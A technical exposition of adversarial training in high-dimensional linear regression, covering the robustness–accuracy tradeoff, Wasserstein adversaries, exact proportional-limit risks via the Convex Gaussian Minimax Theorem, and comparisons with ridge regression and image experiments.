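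The true weights can be fragile even when all features have the same variance. Dohmatob and Scetbon give an example with independent features of variance 1, where the j-th true weight is 1/j and the adversary may change every feature by up to ε_test. The harm depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is about log p for the true weights. If the budget is about 1/log p and the noise is small, the true weights have an AR of order 1, while the lowest possible AR goes to 0 as p grows.

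With a million features, noiseless labels and a budget of 0.072, which is 1/log p, the true weights sum to 14.4 and have an AR of 1.09 (again not divided by p). A model that keeps the 191 largest weights and sets the others to zero has an AR of 0.23 and an SR of 0.005, or 0.3% of the signal variance. Under a Euclidean attack with the same budget, the true weights would have an AR of less than 0.01.

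### An adversary with an average budget

So far the adversary has had the same budget for every example. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary whose budget is an average. The adversary can replace the test distribution with any other distribution within Wasserstein-2 distance ε_test. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square length the inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary can't change labels, but it can leave some inputs alone and move others much further than ε_test. A separate budget for every example corresponds to the Wasserstein-∞ distance, which measures the longest move instead of the average one.

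The best attack still moves each input along the weight vector, so the remaining choice is how far to move each one. Moving an input by a length m raises the absolute error from |r| to |r| + m‖θ‖. By the triangle inequality for root mean squares, the root mean square of this sum is at most that of |r| plus ‖θ‖ times that of m. Equality holds when m is proportional to |r|. The adversary therefore spends its budget where the model is already wrong, and moves an input with twice the error twice as far. After division by p, the result is the formula that Mehrabi and colleagues prove by a duality argument:

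AR = (√SR + ε_test N)²

Multiplying out gives the earlier formula for AR with 1 in place of k in the cross term. The constant √(2/π) came from having to treat all examples alike. The new formula does not require Gaussian features, since it uses the mean squared error but not the mean absolute error.

Mehrabi and colleagues note that this adversary is at least as strong as the one with a fixed budget per example. For linear regression with Gaussian features, it raises the adversarial risk by a factor of at most 2/(1 + k) ≈ 1.112, reached when √SR = ε_test N. For the true weights with σ = V = 1 and a budget of 0.5, AR is 2.25 under this adversary and 2.048 under the fixed-budget one.

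The noiseless case changes more. With σ = 0, the risk of the model cθ0 is

AR = (1 − c + ε_test c)²V²

The expression in brackets is linear in c, so its minimum is at one end. The thresholds k and 1/k merge into a single threshold at 1, and the range of budgets in which a partly shrunken model was best disappears. Up to a budget of 1, the true weights minimise both risks, so the curve is a single point. Above 1, the zero predictor has the lowest AR, and the curve runs all the way from the true weights to it. Just above 1, though, the zero predictor lowers AR only slightly, from 1.02V² to V² at a budget of 1.01.

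With noise, the model with the lowest AR has a closed form, which the fixed-budget adversary did not allow. For the weights cθ0, √AR is √(σ² + (1 − c)²V²) + ε_test cV. Setting its derivative in c to zero gives

c = 1 − ε_test σ/(V√(1 − ε_test²))

The lowest AR is (ε_test V + σ√(1 − ε_test²))², and reaching it raises SR by ε_test²σ²/(1 − ε_test²). The zero predictor becomes optimal for AR at a budget of V/√(V² + σ²), which is the correlation between the label and its best prediction, without the factor 1.253.

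For σ = V = 1 and a budget of 0.5, the best model under the average-budget attack has c = 0.423, SR = 1.333 and AR = 1.866. The best model under the fixed-budget attack has c = 0.517, SR = 1.233 and AR = 1.758. The models on both optimal curves are scaled-down copies of the true weights, so with unlimited data, adversarial training with a fixed budget per example also traces the curve for the average-budget adversary. The training budget would have to go up to 0.58 rather than 0.5 to reach the end of that curve.

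Mehrabi and colleagues derive the whole curve with the same weighted sum as in Proposition 3.2 of Javanmard and colleagues, but for any covariance Σ. The optimal weights are either zero or a ridge solution (Σ + γI)⁻¹Σθ0, where γ satisfies the earlier equation with k = 1. For independent features, the zero solution is optimal for every λ up to ε_test√(1 + σ²/V²) − 1, so once the budget is above the threshold, a range of λ gives the same end point of the curve.

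One plot shows the curves for ten features, a noise variance of 1 and a budget of 1, with a correlation of ρ^|i − j| between features i and j. The curves for all values of ρ start at the same point. That point belongs to the true weights, whose standard risk depends only on the noise and whose adversarial risk depends only on the noise, the budget and the norm of the weights. At the other end of the curve, both risks rise as ρ goes from small to moderate values, then fall after some value of ρ. In a plot for independent features and several budgets, the curve gets longer as the budget grows, as the formula for the rise in standard risk predicts.

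In the last regression problem in the same work, the labels are a random quadratic function of ten inputs plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. The model is a neural network with one hidden layer. Its first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. Mehrabi and colleagues approximate the adversarial risk to first order in the budget, which is 0.2, and estimate the risks from 500,000 inputs. Widening the network from 250 to 1,000 hidden units lowers both risks but does not shorten the optimal curve.

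## Data in proportion to dimension: the exact risks of the trained model

With unlimited data, adversarial training returns a multiple of the true weights θ0, but with n = δp examples, the trained weights also fit chance patterns in the sample. The effect of these patterns does not fade as p grows, because there are still only δ examples per weight. For instance, least squares with σ = V = 1 and δ = 2 has an SR close to 2 at every large p, twice that of the true weights.

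The trained weights still have a simple form. Rotating the inputs in a way that leaves θ0 in place does not change the distribution of the data, and the training objective depends on θ only through its length and its inner products with the inputs. No direction at right angles to θ0 is therefore special, and the trained weights are

θ = cθ0 + a vector of length d√p in a random direction at right angles to θ0

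By Pythagoras, their risks follow from

SR = σ² + (1 − c)²V² + d²

N² = c²V² + d²

With unlimited data, d is 0, but with finite data the random part adds d² to both SR and N², which raises both risks. In the proportional limit, where n and p grow together with n/p held at δ, c and d converge to fixed values that can be calculated from a theorem of Javanmard and colleagues.

### Theorem 3.3 and Corollary 3.4

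Let α be the distance between the trained and the true weights, divided by √p, so that SR = σ² + α². Theorem 3.3 of Javanmard and colleagues gives the limits of α and N for every training budget ε > 0 and every δ > 0. It also covers ε = 0 when δ is above 1; below 1, least squares has many solutions. Finding the limits means solving an optimisation problem in five numbers, whose size does not depend on p:

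maximise over β, q and τ_h, and within that minimise over α and τ_g, the function

D = δβ(α² + σ²)/(2(τ_g + β)) + δE − α(q² + β²)/(2τ_h) + q√(α²β²/τ_h² + V²) − ατ_h/2 + βτ_g/2

All five numbers are non-negative, and α and β also have upper limits K_α and K_β, constants large enough not to affect the solution. (Javanmard and colleagues write γ for q, but γ already stands for something else here.) The term E depends on the ratio

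b = q(τ_g + β)/(δεβ√(α² + σ²))

If b is at most k = √(2/π), then E = 0. Otherwise

E = β²(α² + σ²)/(2τ_g(τ_g + β)) · (erf(τ*/√2) − bτ*)

where τ* is the unique solution of

b = (β/τ_g)τ + τ·erf(τ/√2) + k·e^(−τ²/2)

Here erf(x/√2) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −x and x.

The problem has a unique solution, whose values carry a star. As n and p grow, the squared distance ‖θ − θ0‖²/p of the trained weights converges in probability to α*², and their norm N converges to

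β*τ*√(α*² + σ²)/(ετ_g*)

Corollary 3.4 puts these limits into the formulas for the two risks. With M = β*τ*/(ετ_g*),

SR → σ² + α*²

AR → (σ² + α*²)(1 + ε_test²M² + 2k·ε_test·M)

Here M = N/√SR, the inverse of the ratio A from the unlimited-data case. The training budget enters through the solution of the min-max problem, and the test budget appears only in the last line.

The table lists what each number measures at the solution and its value for σ = V = 1, two examples per weight and a training budget of 0.5. The values come from solving the equations numerically.

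| Number | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Distance of the trained weights from θ0, divided by √p | 0.649 |
| τ_g | Length of the random part of the weights, divided by √p; equal to d | 0.506 |
| β | Strength with which the training examples together pull the fit towards their labels | 1.641 |
| q | Strength with which the penalty on length pulls the weights towards zero | 1.029 |
| τ_h | Length of the sum of two vectors: the random part of the examples' pull, and the pull towards zero | 1.250 |
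| τ* | Error size, in units of √SR, below which training fits an example exactly | 0.101 |

In this example SR is 1.421 and N is 0.780. Since N² − α² = (2c − 1)V², the shrinkage factor c is 0.594. At a test budget of 0.5, AR is 2.314, compared with 1.758 for the model trained with the same training budget on unlimited data.

### Rewriting the loss so that it is linear in the data

The proof starts by using the closed form of the worst perturbation to write adversarial training as minimising the sum of (|r_i| + ε‖θ‖)² over the training examples, where r_i is the residual of example i. This sum is hard to analyse directly because the n × p matrix X of training inputs appears inside n absolute values.

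Javanmard and colleagues move it out by giving the residuals variables of their own. Let z = (θ − θ0)/√p, let ω be the vector of label noise divided by √p, and let v be a vector of n numbers that must equal ω − Xz. The entries of v are then the residuals in units of √p. To enforce the constraint they add a multiplier u with one entry per example, which gives the problem

minimise over z and v, maximise over u: (1/√p)·uᵀ(Xz − ω + v) + ℓ(v, z)

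where ℓ(v, z) is the sum of (|v_i| + εN)² over the examples, divided by 2p. If v differs from ω − Xz, the maximisation over u can make the first term as large as it likes, so the minimiser must satisfy the constraint. The new problem therefore has the same solution as the old one.

Introducing the multiplier u adds a maximisation just after the proof removed one, but X then appears only in the product uᵀXz, which is linear in X. At the solution, example i pulls on the fit with a force proportional to u_i, and |u_i| = (|v_i| + εN)/√p for every example with a non-zero residual. The length of u is β.

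### The Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem

The next step removes the matrix. It uses a theorem that Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, proved for problems of the form

minimise over z, maximise over u: uᵀXz + ψ(z, u)

where X has independent standard Gaussian entries. They call this the primary problem and compare it with an auxiliary problem that has no matrix:

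minimise over z, maximise over u: ‖z‖·gᵀu + ‖u‖·hᵀz + ψ(z, u)

Here g and h are independent standard Gaussian vectors, where g has one entry per example and h has one per weight. With p = 1000 and δ = 2, the auxiliary problem contains 3,000 random numbers instead of the two million in X.

The two problems look unrelated, but their random terms have similar statistics. For fixed z and u, uᵀXz is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ‖z‖²‖u‖². Its replacement has mean 0 and twice that variance. Adding one more independent Gaussian variable, multiplied by ‖z‖‖u‖, to the primary problem makes the variances equal. An older theorem by Gordon then compares the two optimal values, and removing the extra variable afterwards costs only a factor of 2 in the probabilities:

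P(primary value < x) ≤ 2·P(auxiliary value ≤ x), for every number x

So if the auxiliary value almost certainly exceeds some number, the primary value almost certainly does too. This part requires only that z and u range over closed, bounded sets and that ψ is continuous.

A well-known use of this bound is to bound from below the smallest singular value of a Gaussian matrix, which is the least factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. For a matrix with 400 rows and 100 columns, the primary problem involves 40,000 random entries, but the auxiliary problem can be solved in one line. Its value is ‖g‖ − ‖h‖, or about 20 − 10 = 10. The matrix therefore stretches every vector by a factor of at least 5 with probability above 99%.

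A lower bound alone is not enough to find the risks of a trained model. The contribution of Thrampoulidis and colleagues is a matching upper bound under convexity. If z and u range over convex sets, and ψ is convex in z and concave in u, then the probability that the primary value is more than t away from any given number is at most twice the corresponding probability for the auxiliary value. When the auxiliary value concentrates around a number, the primary value concentrates around the same one. (The singular-value example does not meet these conditions, because the unit sphere is not convex.)

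The risks depend on the solution as well as the optimal value, and the third part of the theorem covers the length of the solution. Suppose the auxiliary value and the length of the auxiliary solution both converge, and the auxiliary objective grows at least quadratically as ‖z‖ moves away from the length of the solution. Then the length of the primary solution converges to the same limit as the length of the auxiliary solution. For adversarial training this length is ‖θ − θ0‖/√p, which is α.

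Adversarial training meets most of the conditions, since the features are independent Gaussian variables and the loss is jointly convex in the weights and residuals. The only unmet condition is that the weights and multipliers lie in bounded sets, because both can be arbitrarily large. Javanmard and colleagues therefore limit the lengths of z and u to K_α and K_β and prove that these limits do not change the result. For u, they show that the length of the optimal multiplier is bounded with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−cn) for some constant c > 0.

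They remark that the analysis extends to correlated Gaussian features but leave out the longer derivation. The theorem does not cover other distributions, although Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that many results about Gaussian matrices hold more widely.

### From vectors to five numbers

The auxiliary problem still contains vectors with n and p entries. The reduction to single numbers removes them one at a time.

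The multiplier u enters only through its length β and its inner product with ‖z‖g − ω + v. Its best direction is along that vector, which leaves

(β/√p)·‖αg − ω + v‖ + (β/√p)·hᵀz + ℓ(v, z)

The weights enter through α, N and hᵀz. Javanmard and colleagues write ℓ as a maximum over linear functions of z, which introduces a vector of length q, and then solve for the best directions of this vector and z. The random vector h pushes the weights away from θ0 in a random direction, and the penalty on N pulls them towards zero.

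The numbers τ_g and τ_h come from an identity that replaces a length by a square:

‖x‖ = the minimum over τ > 0 of ‖x‖²/(2τ) + τ/2

The minimum is at τ = ‖x‖. Squares are easier to handle because a sum of squares splits into one term per example. With N held fixed, minimising over v becomes n separate problems in one variable each. With a = ω − αg, the problem for an example is to find the number v_i that minimises

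(β/(2τ_g))·(v_i − a_i)² + ½(|v_i| + εN)²

Each a_i is Gaussian with variance α² + σ², which is SR. The solution is a soft threshold. With m = τ_g/β,

- if |a_i| is at most mεN, then v_i = 0;
- otherwise v_i has the sign of a_i and the size (|a_i| − mεN)/(1 + m).

The remaining terms are averages over many independent Gaussian variables, so they converge to their expected values. The error function in E comes from these expected values. Similarly, ‖h‖²/p converges to 1.

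The derivation swaps the order of a minimisation and a maximisation, but the auxiliary problem does not obviously have the convex-concave structure that the swap requires. Javanmard and colleagues justify the swap through the primary problem, which does have this structure. They also have to show that the solution of the random problem converges to that of the limiting one, when the averages only give pointwise convergence of the objective. Pointwise convergence is enough here because, for convex functions, it implies uniform convergence on bounded sets. The limit α* is unique because D is jointly strictly convex in α and τ_g.

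The method is now standard in high-dimensional estimation. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) lists uses in regularised logistic regression, boosting and phase retrieval, and applies it to adversarially trained regression on random features. Researchers have since extended exact analysis in the proportional limit to robust classification, most recently in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026).

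### A plainer reading: absolute errors plus a ridge penalty

The first-order condition for the trained weights gives a more familiar description of them. Let r be the vector of training residuals, ‖r‖₁ the sum of their absolute values, and θ̂ the trained weights. Multiplying out the squares, the training objective is half of

‖r‖² + 2ε‖θ‖·‖r‖₁ + nε²‖θ‖²

The middle term is a product of two quantities that depend on θ. By the product rule, its gradient at θ̂ is the gradient it would have if one factor at a time were a constant. The gradient of ‖θ‖ is θ/‖θ‖, the same as that of ‖θ‖²/(2‖θ̂‖) at the point θ̂. Therefore θ̂ also satisfies the first-order condition for minimising

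½‖r‖² + ε‖θ̂‖·‖r‖₁ + ½nμ‖θ‖²

with ‖θ̂‖ and μ treated as constants, where

μ = ε² + ε·(average absolute residual)/‖θ̂‖

This objective is convex, so the trained model θ̂ minimises it. It is the sum of a squared-error term, an absolute-error term and a ridge penalty. With residuals measured in units of √p, the absolute-error term is εN‖r‖₁. In the case with two examples per weight, εN is 0.39 and μ is 0.66.

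One cannot train the model this way directly, because the two constants depend on the solution. But the description shows that the adversary, besides penalizing long weight vectors, penalizes small training errors more heavily relative to large ones than squared error does.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, find that adversarial training can be equivalent to ridge regression when there are more examples than weights, the budget is suitable, and the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. In the Gaussian model this equivalence is exact with unlimited data. At finite δ the two methods differ because the absolute-error term treats some training examples in a way that ridge regression never does.

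The soft threshold also describes how training on a single example changes the model's error on it. The number a_i is distributed like the trained model's error on a fresh example, while v_i is distributed like a training residual. Training reduces the error by an amount that depends on m. For least squares, ε = 0 and m = 1/(δ − 1), so each training residual is 1 − 1/δ times the corresponding fresh error. With two examples per weight, training halves the error on each example. Adversarial training first subtracts mεN from the size of the error, then divides by 1 + m as least squares does.

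Setting the derivatives of D to zero and eliminating variables gives two relations that are easier to use than D itself. With F = erf(τ*/√2),

c = δ(m + F)/(1 + m)

1 − c = δmμ

In the example m = 0.308 and F = 0.080, so the first relation gives c = 2 × 0.388/1.308 ≈ 0.594, as before.

These relations also recover the unlimited-data formula. When δ is large, m and F are small, F is close to kmε/A, and the average absolute residual approaches k√(p·SR), so μ approaches ε² + kεA. Then c ≈ δm(1 + kε/A) and 1 − c ≈ δm(ε² + kεA). Dividing the second by the first gives

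(1 − c)/c = (ε² + kεA)/(1 + kε/A)

which is the γ that adversarial training has with unlimited data. Theorem 3.3 therefore leads to the correct limit. The wrong equation in the published proof of Theorem 3.5 comes from the later step that approximates D for large δ.

### Some training examples are fitted exactly

A penalty on absolute errors tends to make some of them exactly zero. Suppose we summarise the values 0, 1 and 5 by a single number. Minimising half the sum of squared errors gives the mean, 2. Adding w times the sum of absolute errors moves the answer to 2 − w/3 until w reaches 3. For larger w the answer stays at exactly 1, because moving away from 1 in either direction would increase the weighted absolute errors by more than it could reduce the squared-error term.

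Adversarially trained regression can fit some of its training examples exactly. Even then, the adversary can create an error of ε‖θ‖ on those examples, and any residual adds to that error. As the residual passes through zero, the slope of the loss therefore jumps from −ε‖θ‖ to ε‖θ‖, and the model keeps fitting the example exactly unless the pull from the rest of the training set exceeds ε‖θ‖.

The soft threshold sets an example's residual to zero when |a_i| ≤ mεN, and a_i is Gaussian with standard deviation √SR. Rearranging the formula for N in Theorem 3.3 gives τ* = mεN/√SR, so the probability of a zero residual is erf(τ*/√2). In the proportional limit, adversarial training therefore fits a fraction F = erf(τ*/√2) of the training examples exactly. In the worked example this is 8.0%, or about 160 of 2,000 training examples when p = 1000.

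The p weights can satisfy at most p independent equations, so there can be at most p exact fits. The relation for c is consistent with this limit, because c is at most 1 and so δF is at most 1 − (δ − 1)m, which is below 1 whenever δ is above 1.

As data become plentiful, the fraction F of training examples that the model fits exactly goes to 0, but the number does not. For large δ, δF approaches kεc/(A + kε), which is 0.081 at σ = V = 1 and a training budget of 0.5. A model with 1,000 weights would then fit about 81 of its training examples exactly. With fewer examples than weights, the model can fit every example exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues show that in that case it is the minimum-norm interpolator for all training budgets below a threshold.

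### The budget at which the trained weights become zero

At the other extreme, a large enough training budget makes the trained model the zero predictor. With unlimited data and σ = V = 1, the threshold is 0.886. With a finite sample, it is the smallest budget at which no small step away from zero weights lowers the training objective.

Take a step of length η in a direction e of length 1. The residual of example i changes from y_i to y_i − η·x_i·e, and the adversary adds εη. To first order in η, half the sum of the squared attacked errors changes by

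η(ε‖y‖₁ − eᵀXᵀy)

The direction that lowers it most is along Xᵀy, where eᵀXᵀy equals ‖Xᵀy‖. The training objective is convex, so if no small step lowers it, no large one does. The trained weights are therefore exactly zero when

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁

Both lengths have simple limits. Each label is Gaussian with variance p(V² + σ²), so ‖y‖₁ is close to n·k·√(p(V² + σ²)). The vector Xᵀy is the sum of the n vectors y_i·x_i. Their squared lengths add up to about n·p²(V² + σ²). The products between different examples add about n²pV², because y_i·x_i has θ0 as its average. Dividing the sum of these two by the square of ‖y‖₁ and taking the root gives

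ε = √(π/2)·√(V²/(V² + σ²) + 1/δ)

With σ = V = 1, the budget is 1.25 at δ = 2 and 0.97 at δ = 10, and it falls toward 0.886 as δ grows. The relations for c and 1 − c give the same value when N goes to 0. This is the case in D where b is at most k and E disappears.

The term 1/δ comes from chance correlations between the features and the labels. At δ = 2 it is as large as the signal term, so half of the squared length of Xᵀy comes from chance. Even if the labels were pure noise (V = 0), the trained weights would stay non-zero up to a budget of 1.253/√δ, which is 0.40 with ten examples per weight.

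With a small sample, adversarial training thus needs a larger budget before it returns zero weights, even though the sample gives less evidence about the features. At a training and test budget of 1 and σ = V = 1, the zero predictor has the lowest AR of any model, but adversarial training with two examples per weight still returns non-zero weights.

### Theory against simulation

Javanmard and colleagues checked the theorem with p = 1000, σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5. For several values of δ, they minimised the training objective by gradient descent over a range of training budgets and calculated the SR and AR of each solution. The resulting points lie close to the theoretical curves from Corollary 3.4, which move towards the optimal curve as δ grows.

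Theorem 3.3 is a limit result with no rate of convergence, so the simulation is needed to check the formulas at finite size. It shows that they are already useful with 1,000 features in this example. The evidence is a visual comparison at one noise level and one test budget, with no measure of the remaining error.

When δ is above 1, each curve starts at the least-squares solution, where SR = σ²δ/(δ − 1) and N² = V² + σ²/(δ − 1). With σ = V = 1, SR and N² are equal there, so AR is 2.048 times SR. The curve for ten examples per weight starts at SR = 1.111 and AR = 2.275, and the curve for 100 starts at SR = 1.010 and AR = 2.069. The optimal curve starts at SR = 1 and AR = 2.048. Every curve ends at the zero predictor, where both risks are 2.

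In the next table, the training budget is fixed at 0.5 and the sample grows. The values come from solving the limiting equations, not from simulations. The last column gives the number of training examples that a model with 1,000 weights fits exactly.

| δ | c | d² | SR | AR at ε_test = 0.5 | Exact fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.256 | 1.421 | 2.314 | 160 |
| 10 | 0.539 | 0.037 | 1.249 | 1.842 | 96 |
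| 100 | 0.520 | 0.003 | 1.234 | 1.766 | 83 |
| Unlimited | 0.517 | 0 | 1.233 | 1.758 | 81 |

As δ rises from 10 to 100, the excess of AR over its unlimited-data value falls from 0.083 to 0.008, roughly in proportion to 1/δ. Most of the excess comes from the random part of the weights, since d² falls at about the same rate while c changes little.

With ten examples per weight, training with the test-time attack budget gives an adversarial risk 5% above the lowest possible with unlimited data. With two examples per weight, it gives an adversarial risk of 2.314, which is higher than the zero predictor's 2.

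## More examples than dimensions: when adversarial training lowers standard risk

Adversarial training with a budget of 0 is least squares, which has a standard risk of σ²δ/(δ − 1) when there are more examples than dimensions. This exceeds σ² by σ²/(δ − 1) because least squares fits some of the label noise. Fitting noise also makes the weights longer, so the adversary's penalty on length can remove some of the fitted noise. With noisy labels and unlimited data, every positive training budget raises standard risk, but with a finite sample a small budget lowers it.

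Javanmard and colleagues plot SR against the training budget ε for several values of δ above 1, with σ = V = 1. They compare the curves from Theorem 3.3 with simulations that draw each true weight from a standard Gaussian and average over 100 draws of the features and noise. SR first falls as the budget grows and then rises. When δ is larger, the fall is gentler and the rise begins at a smaller budget. At δ = 10, the curve is nearly flat at ε = 0, and Javanmard and colleagues report that SR starts to rise at about ε = 0.15.

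Solving the limiting equations numerically at δ = 10 gives a minimum SR at a slightly smaller budget, about 0.12. SR is 1.111 for least squares, 1.0993 at a budget of 0.12 and 1.1003 at 0.15, so the curve is too flat near its minimum to locate it by eye. SR returns to the least-squares value at a budget of about 0.23.

Training with a small budget also lowers adversarial risk (AR). At δ = 10, raising the training budget from 0 to 0.12 lowers N² from 1.11 to 0.90 and AR at a test budget of 0.5 from 2.275 to 2.118. Standard risk (SR) also falls over this range, so there is no tradeoff until SR starts to rise.

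### The slope at zero budget

Proposition A.1 of Javanmard and colleagues gives the initial fall for δ above 1. With k = √(2/π) as before,

SR = σ²δ/(δ − 1) − ε · 2kσ³δ^(3/2) / ((δ − 1)²·√(σ² + V²(δ − 1))) + terms of order ε²

The slope is negative for every finite δ above 1, as long as the labels are noisy. Javanmard and colleagues prove this by differentiating the conditions that define the solution of their five-number problem. Working out how a small budget changes the least-squares weights gives the same result.

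Half the training objective is

½‖r‖² + ε‖θ‖·‖r‖₁ + ½nε²‖θ‖²

The last term is of order ε², so it doesn't affect the slope. Least squares minimises ½‖r‖², whose matrix of second derivatives is XᵀX. Adding a small term ε‖θ‖·‖r‖₁ therefore moves the minimiser from the least-squares weights θ̂ to θ̂ − ε(XᵀX)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of ‖θ‖·‖r‖₁ at θ̂. By the product rule,

g = ‖r‖₁ · θ̂/‖θ̂‖ − ‖θ̂‖ · Xᵀsign(r)

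The part along θ̂ shrinks the weights. The part with sign(r) comes from the extra weight that adversarial training puts on small errors.

Let e = θ̂ − θ0 be the error in the least-squares weights. SR contains ‖e‖²/p, so to first order it changes by

−(2ε/p) · eᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹g

The absolute-error part contributes a multiple of eᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀsign(r), which is zero on average. Least squares splits the label noise into a component it can fit, which determines e, and a perpendicular component, r. Because the noise is Gaussian, the two components are independent. Whatever the residuals are, e is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, so its product with any vector built from r and X averages to zero. The fluctuations around zero also vanish in the proportional limit. The absolute-error part therefore moves the weights in a direction unrelated to their error. Exact fits don't alter the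 slope either, since at small budgets they involve only a fraction of order ε of the examples.

For the shrinkage part, we need to calculate eᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹θ̂. Since θ̂ = θ0 + e, this product splits into eᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹θ0, which averages to zero, and eᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹e, which is always positive. The covariance matrix of e is pσ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so the average of the positive term is pσ² times the trace of (XᵀX)⁻². By a standard result for Gaussian matrices, p times this trace converges to δ/(δ − 1)³, so the product converges to σ²δ/(δ − 1)³.

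It remains to find ‖r‖₁/‖θ̂‖. Each least-squares residual is Gaussian with variance pσ²(δ − 1)/δ, and ‖θ̂‖² is p(V² + σ²/(δ − 1)), so

‖r‖₁/‖θ̂‖ = n · kσ√((δ − 1)/δ) / √(V² + σ²/(δ − 1))

Multiplying this by σ²δ/(δ − 1)³ and by −2/p gives the slope in Proposition A.1. The last line of the published proof omits the factor 2, but the preceding line includes it, and the slope in the proposition is correct.

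The slope is the product of two quantities that move in opposite directions as δ changes. The first is the fall in SR per unit of ridge penalty, 2σ²δ²/(δ − 1)³. The second is the ridge penalty per unit of budget, which is the average absolute residual divided by ‖θ̂‖. With σ = V = 1, they simplify to 2δ²/(δ − 1)³ and k(δ − 1)/δ.

| δ | Fall in SR per unit of penalty | Penalty per unit of budget | Slope of SR at ε = 0 |
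|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 36 | 0.27 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.40 | −3.2 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.72 | −0.20 |

Near δ = 1, least squares leaves small residuals, so the adversary creates only a weak penalty. But the weights contain so much fitted noise that even a weak penalty removes a lot of it. The noise is worst in directions where the training inputs vary little, which are also the directions where the penalty shrinks the weights most. The slope diverges as δ approaches 1.

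### The best budget for standard risk when data are plentiful

For large δ the slope is close to −2kσ³/(Vδ), so the benefit of a given small budget falls in proportion to 1/δ. The cost doesn't fall with δ. It is the rise in SR of k²σ²ε², or (2/π)σ²ε², that a small budget causes even with unlimited data. Combining the two gives

SR ≈ σ²δ/(δ − 1) − 2kσ³ε/(Vδ) + k²σ²ε²

This is lowest at

ε = σ/(kVδ) = √(π/2) · σ/(Vδ)

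With σ = V = 1 and δ = 10, the best budget is 0.125, close to both the reported turning point and the numerical minimum. Without the factor of 2 in the slope, the result would be 0.063, about half the true value.

At the best budget, adversarial training has a lower SR than least squares by approximately σ⁴/(V²δ²). At δ = 10 this formula gives 0.01, while the exact reduction is 0.012. At twice the best budget, the two methods have the same SR, and above that adversarial training has a higher SR than least squares.

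A simpler calculation explains the size of the gain. For large δ, the least-squares weights are θ0 plus a random vector whose squared length divided by p is about σ²/δ. Shrinking these weights by a fraction h lowers the random part's contribution to SR from about σ²/δ to (1 − h)²σ²/δ, but adds h²V² because it also shrinks the signal. The sum is lowest when h is about σ²/(V²δ), which is 10% in the example.

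### Adversarial training nearly matches the best ridge regression

In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give the ridge penalty with the lowest SR for independent features of equal variance, which is μ = σ²/(V²δ) in the notation used here. They find that ridge regression with this penalty always has a lower risk than least squares. For large δ and small ε, adversarial training acts like ridge regression with a penalty of kεσ/V. Setting that penalty equal to the best one gives the best budget found above, so the gain σ⁴/(V²δ²) is also the leading term in the gain from the best ridge regression.

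At moderate δ the two methods differ slightly. *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles* (2019) has a closed form for the lowest ridge risk when V = 1. For general V it becomes

SR = σ² + ½(√(B² + 4σ²V²) − B), with B = σ² + V²(δ − 1)

The next table compares this with the lowest SR that adversarial training reaches at any training budget, found by solving the limiting equations numerically with σ = V = 1.

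| δ | SR of least squares | Best training budget | Estimate √(π/2)/δ | SR at best budget | SR of best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.000 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 1.507 | 1.500 |
| 2 | 2.000 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 1.421 | 1.414 |
| 5 | 1.250 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 1.194 | 1.193 |
| 10 | 1.111 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

With two examples per weight, adversarial training achieves 99% of the reduction in SR that the best ridge penalty does. The remaining gap comes from the absolute-error term, which has no first-order effect on SR but at larger budgets adds some randomness to the weights without removing fitted noise. With 1.5 examples per weight, least squares has a higher SR than the zero predictor, 3 against 2.

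In this model, adversarial training thus has no advantage over ridge regression for minimizing SR, except perhaps that its best budget depends less strongly on the noise. The best ridge penalty is proportional to (σ/V)² and the best training budget to σ/V. The adversary's penalty grows with the residuals, so it partly adjusts to the noise automatically. For attacks with a limit on the change in each feature, Ribeiro and colleagues find that the budget with the best error bounds does not depend on the noise variance.

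### The link to neural networks trained on few examples

If one keeps the training budget fixed and increases δ, the linear model reproduces the reversal that Tsipras and colleagues found on images, where adversarial training helped ordinary accuracy only when examples were few. These are the standard risks for σ = V = 1:

| δ | Least squares | Adversarial training, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.000 | 1.421 |
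| 4 | 1.333 | 1.296 |
| 5 | 1.250 | 1.278 |
| 10 | 1.111 | 1.249 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.234 |

Adversarial training stops lowering standard risk and starts raising it at about 4.5 examples per weight. For small budgets, this happens near δ = 2√(π/2)·σ/(Vε), or about 25 examples per weight at a budget of 0.1. More data removes the noise that the adversarial penalty was correcting, but the penalty keeps shrinking the signal.

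Tsipras and colleagues explain the benefit as a form of data augmentation, in which the network learns from perturbed images to ignore changes that should not matter. They suggest that the benefit was weaker on CIFAR-10 because insensitivity to such perturbations may matter less for that task. They also note that in a finite sample some features correlate with the label by chance, and an ordinary classifier puts weight on them anyway. This is close to the linear model's explanation, since the fitted noise in that model consists of exactly such weights.

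On the full MNIST training set, they also found that a small budget helped and a large one hurt. The ordinary network classified 99.31% of test images correctly. Adversarial training against Euclidean perturbations gave 99.41% at a budget of 0.5, 99.24% at 1.5 and 97.79% at 2.5. The improvement at 0.5 is ten images out of 10,000, so it could be chance. On CIFAR-10, even the smallest Euclidean budget, 20/255, lowered accuracy from 92.20% to 91.77%.

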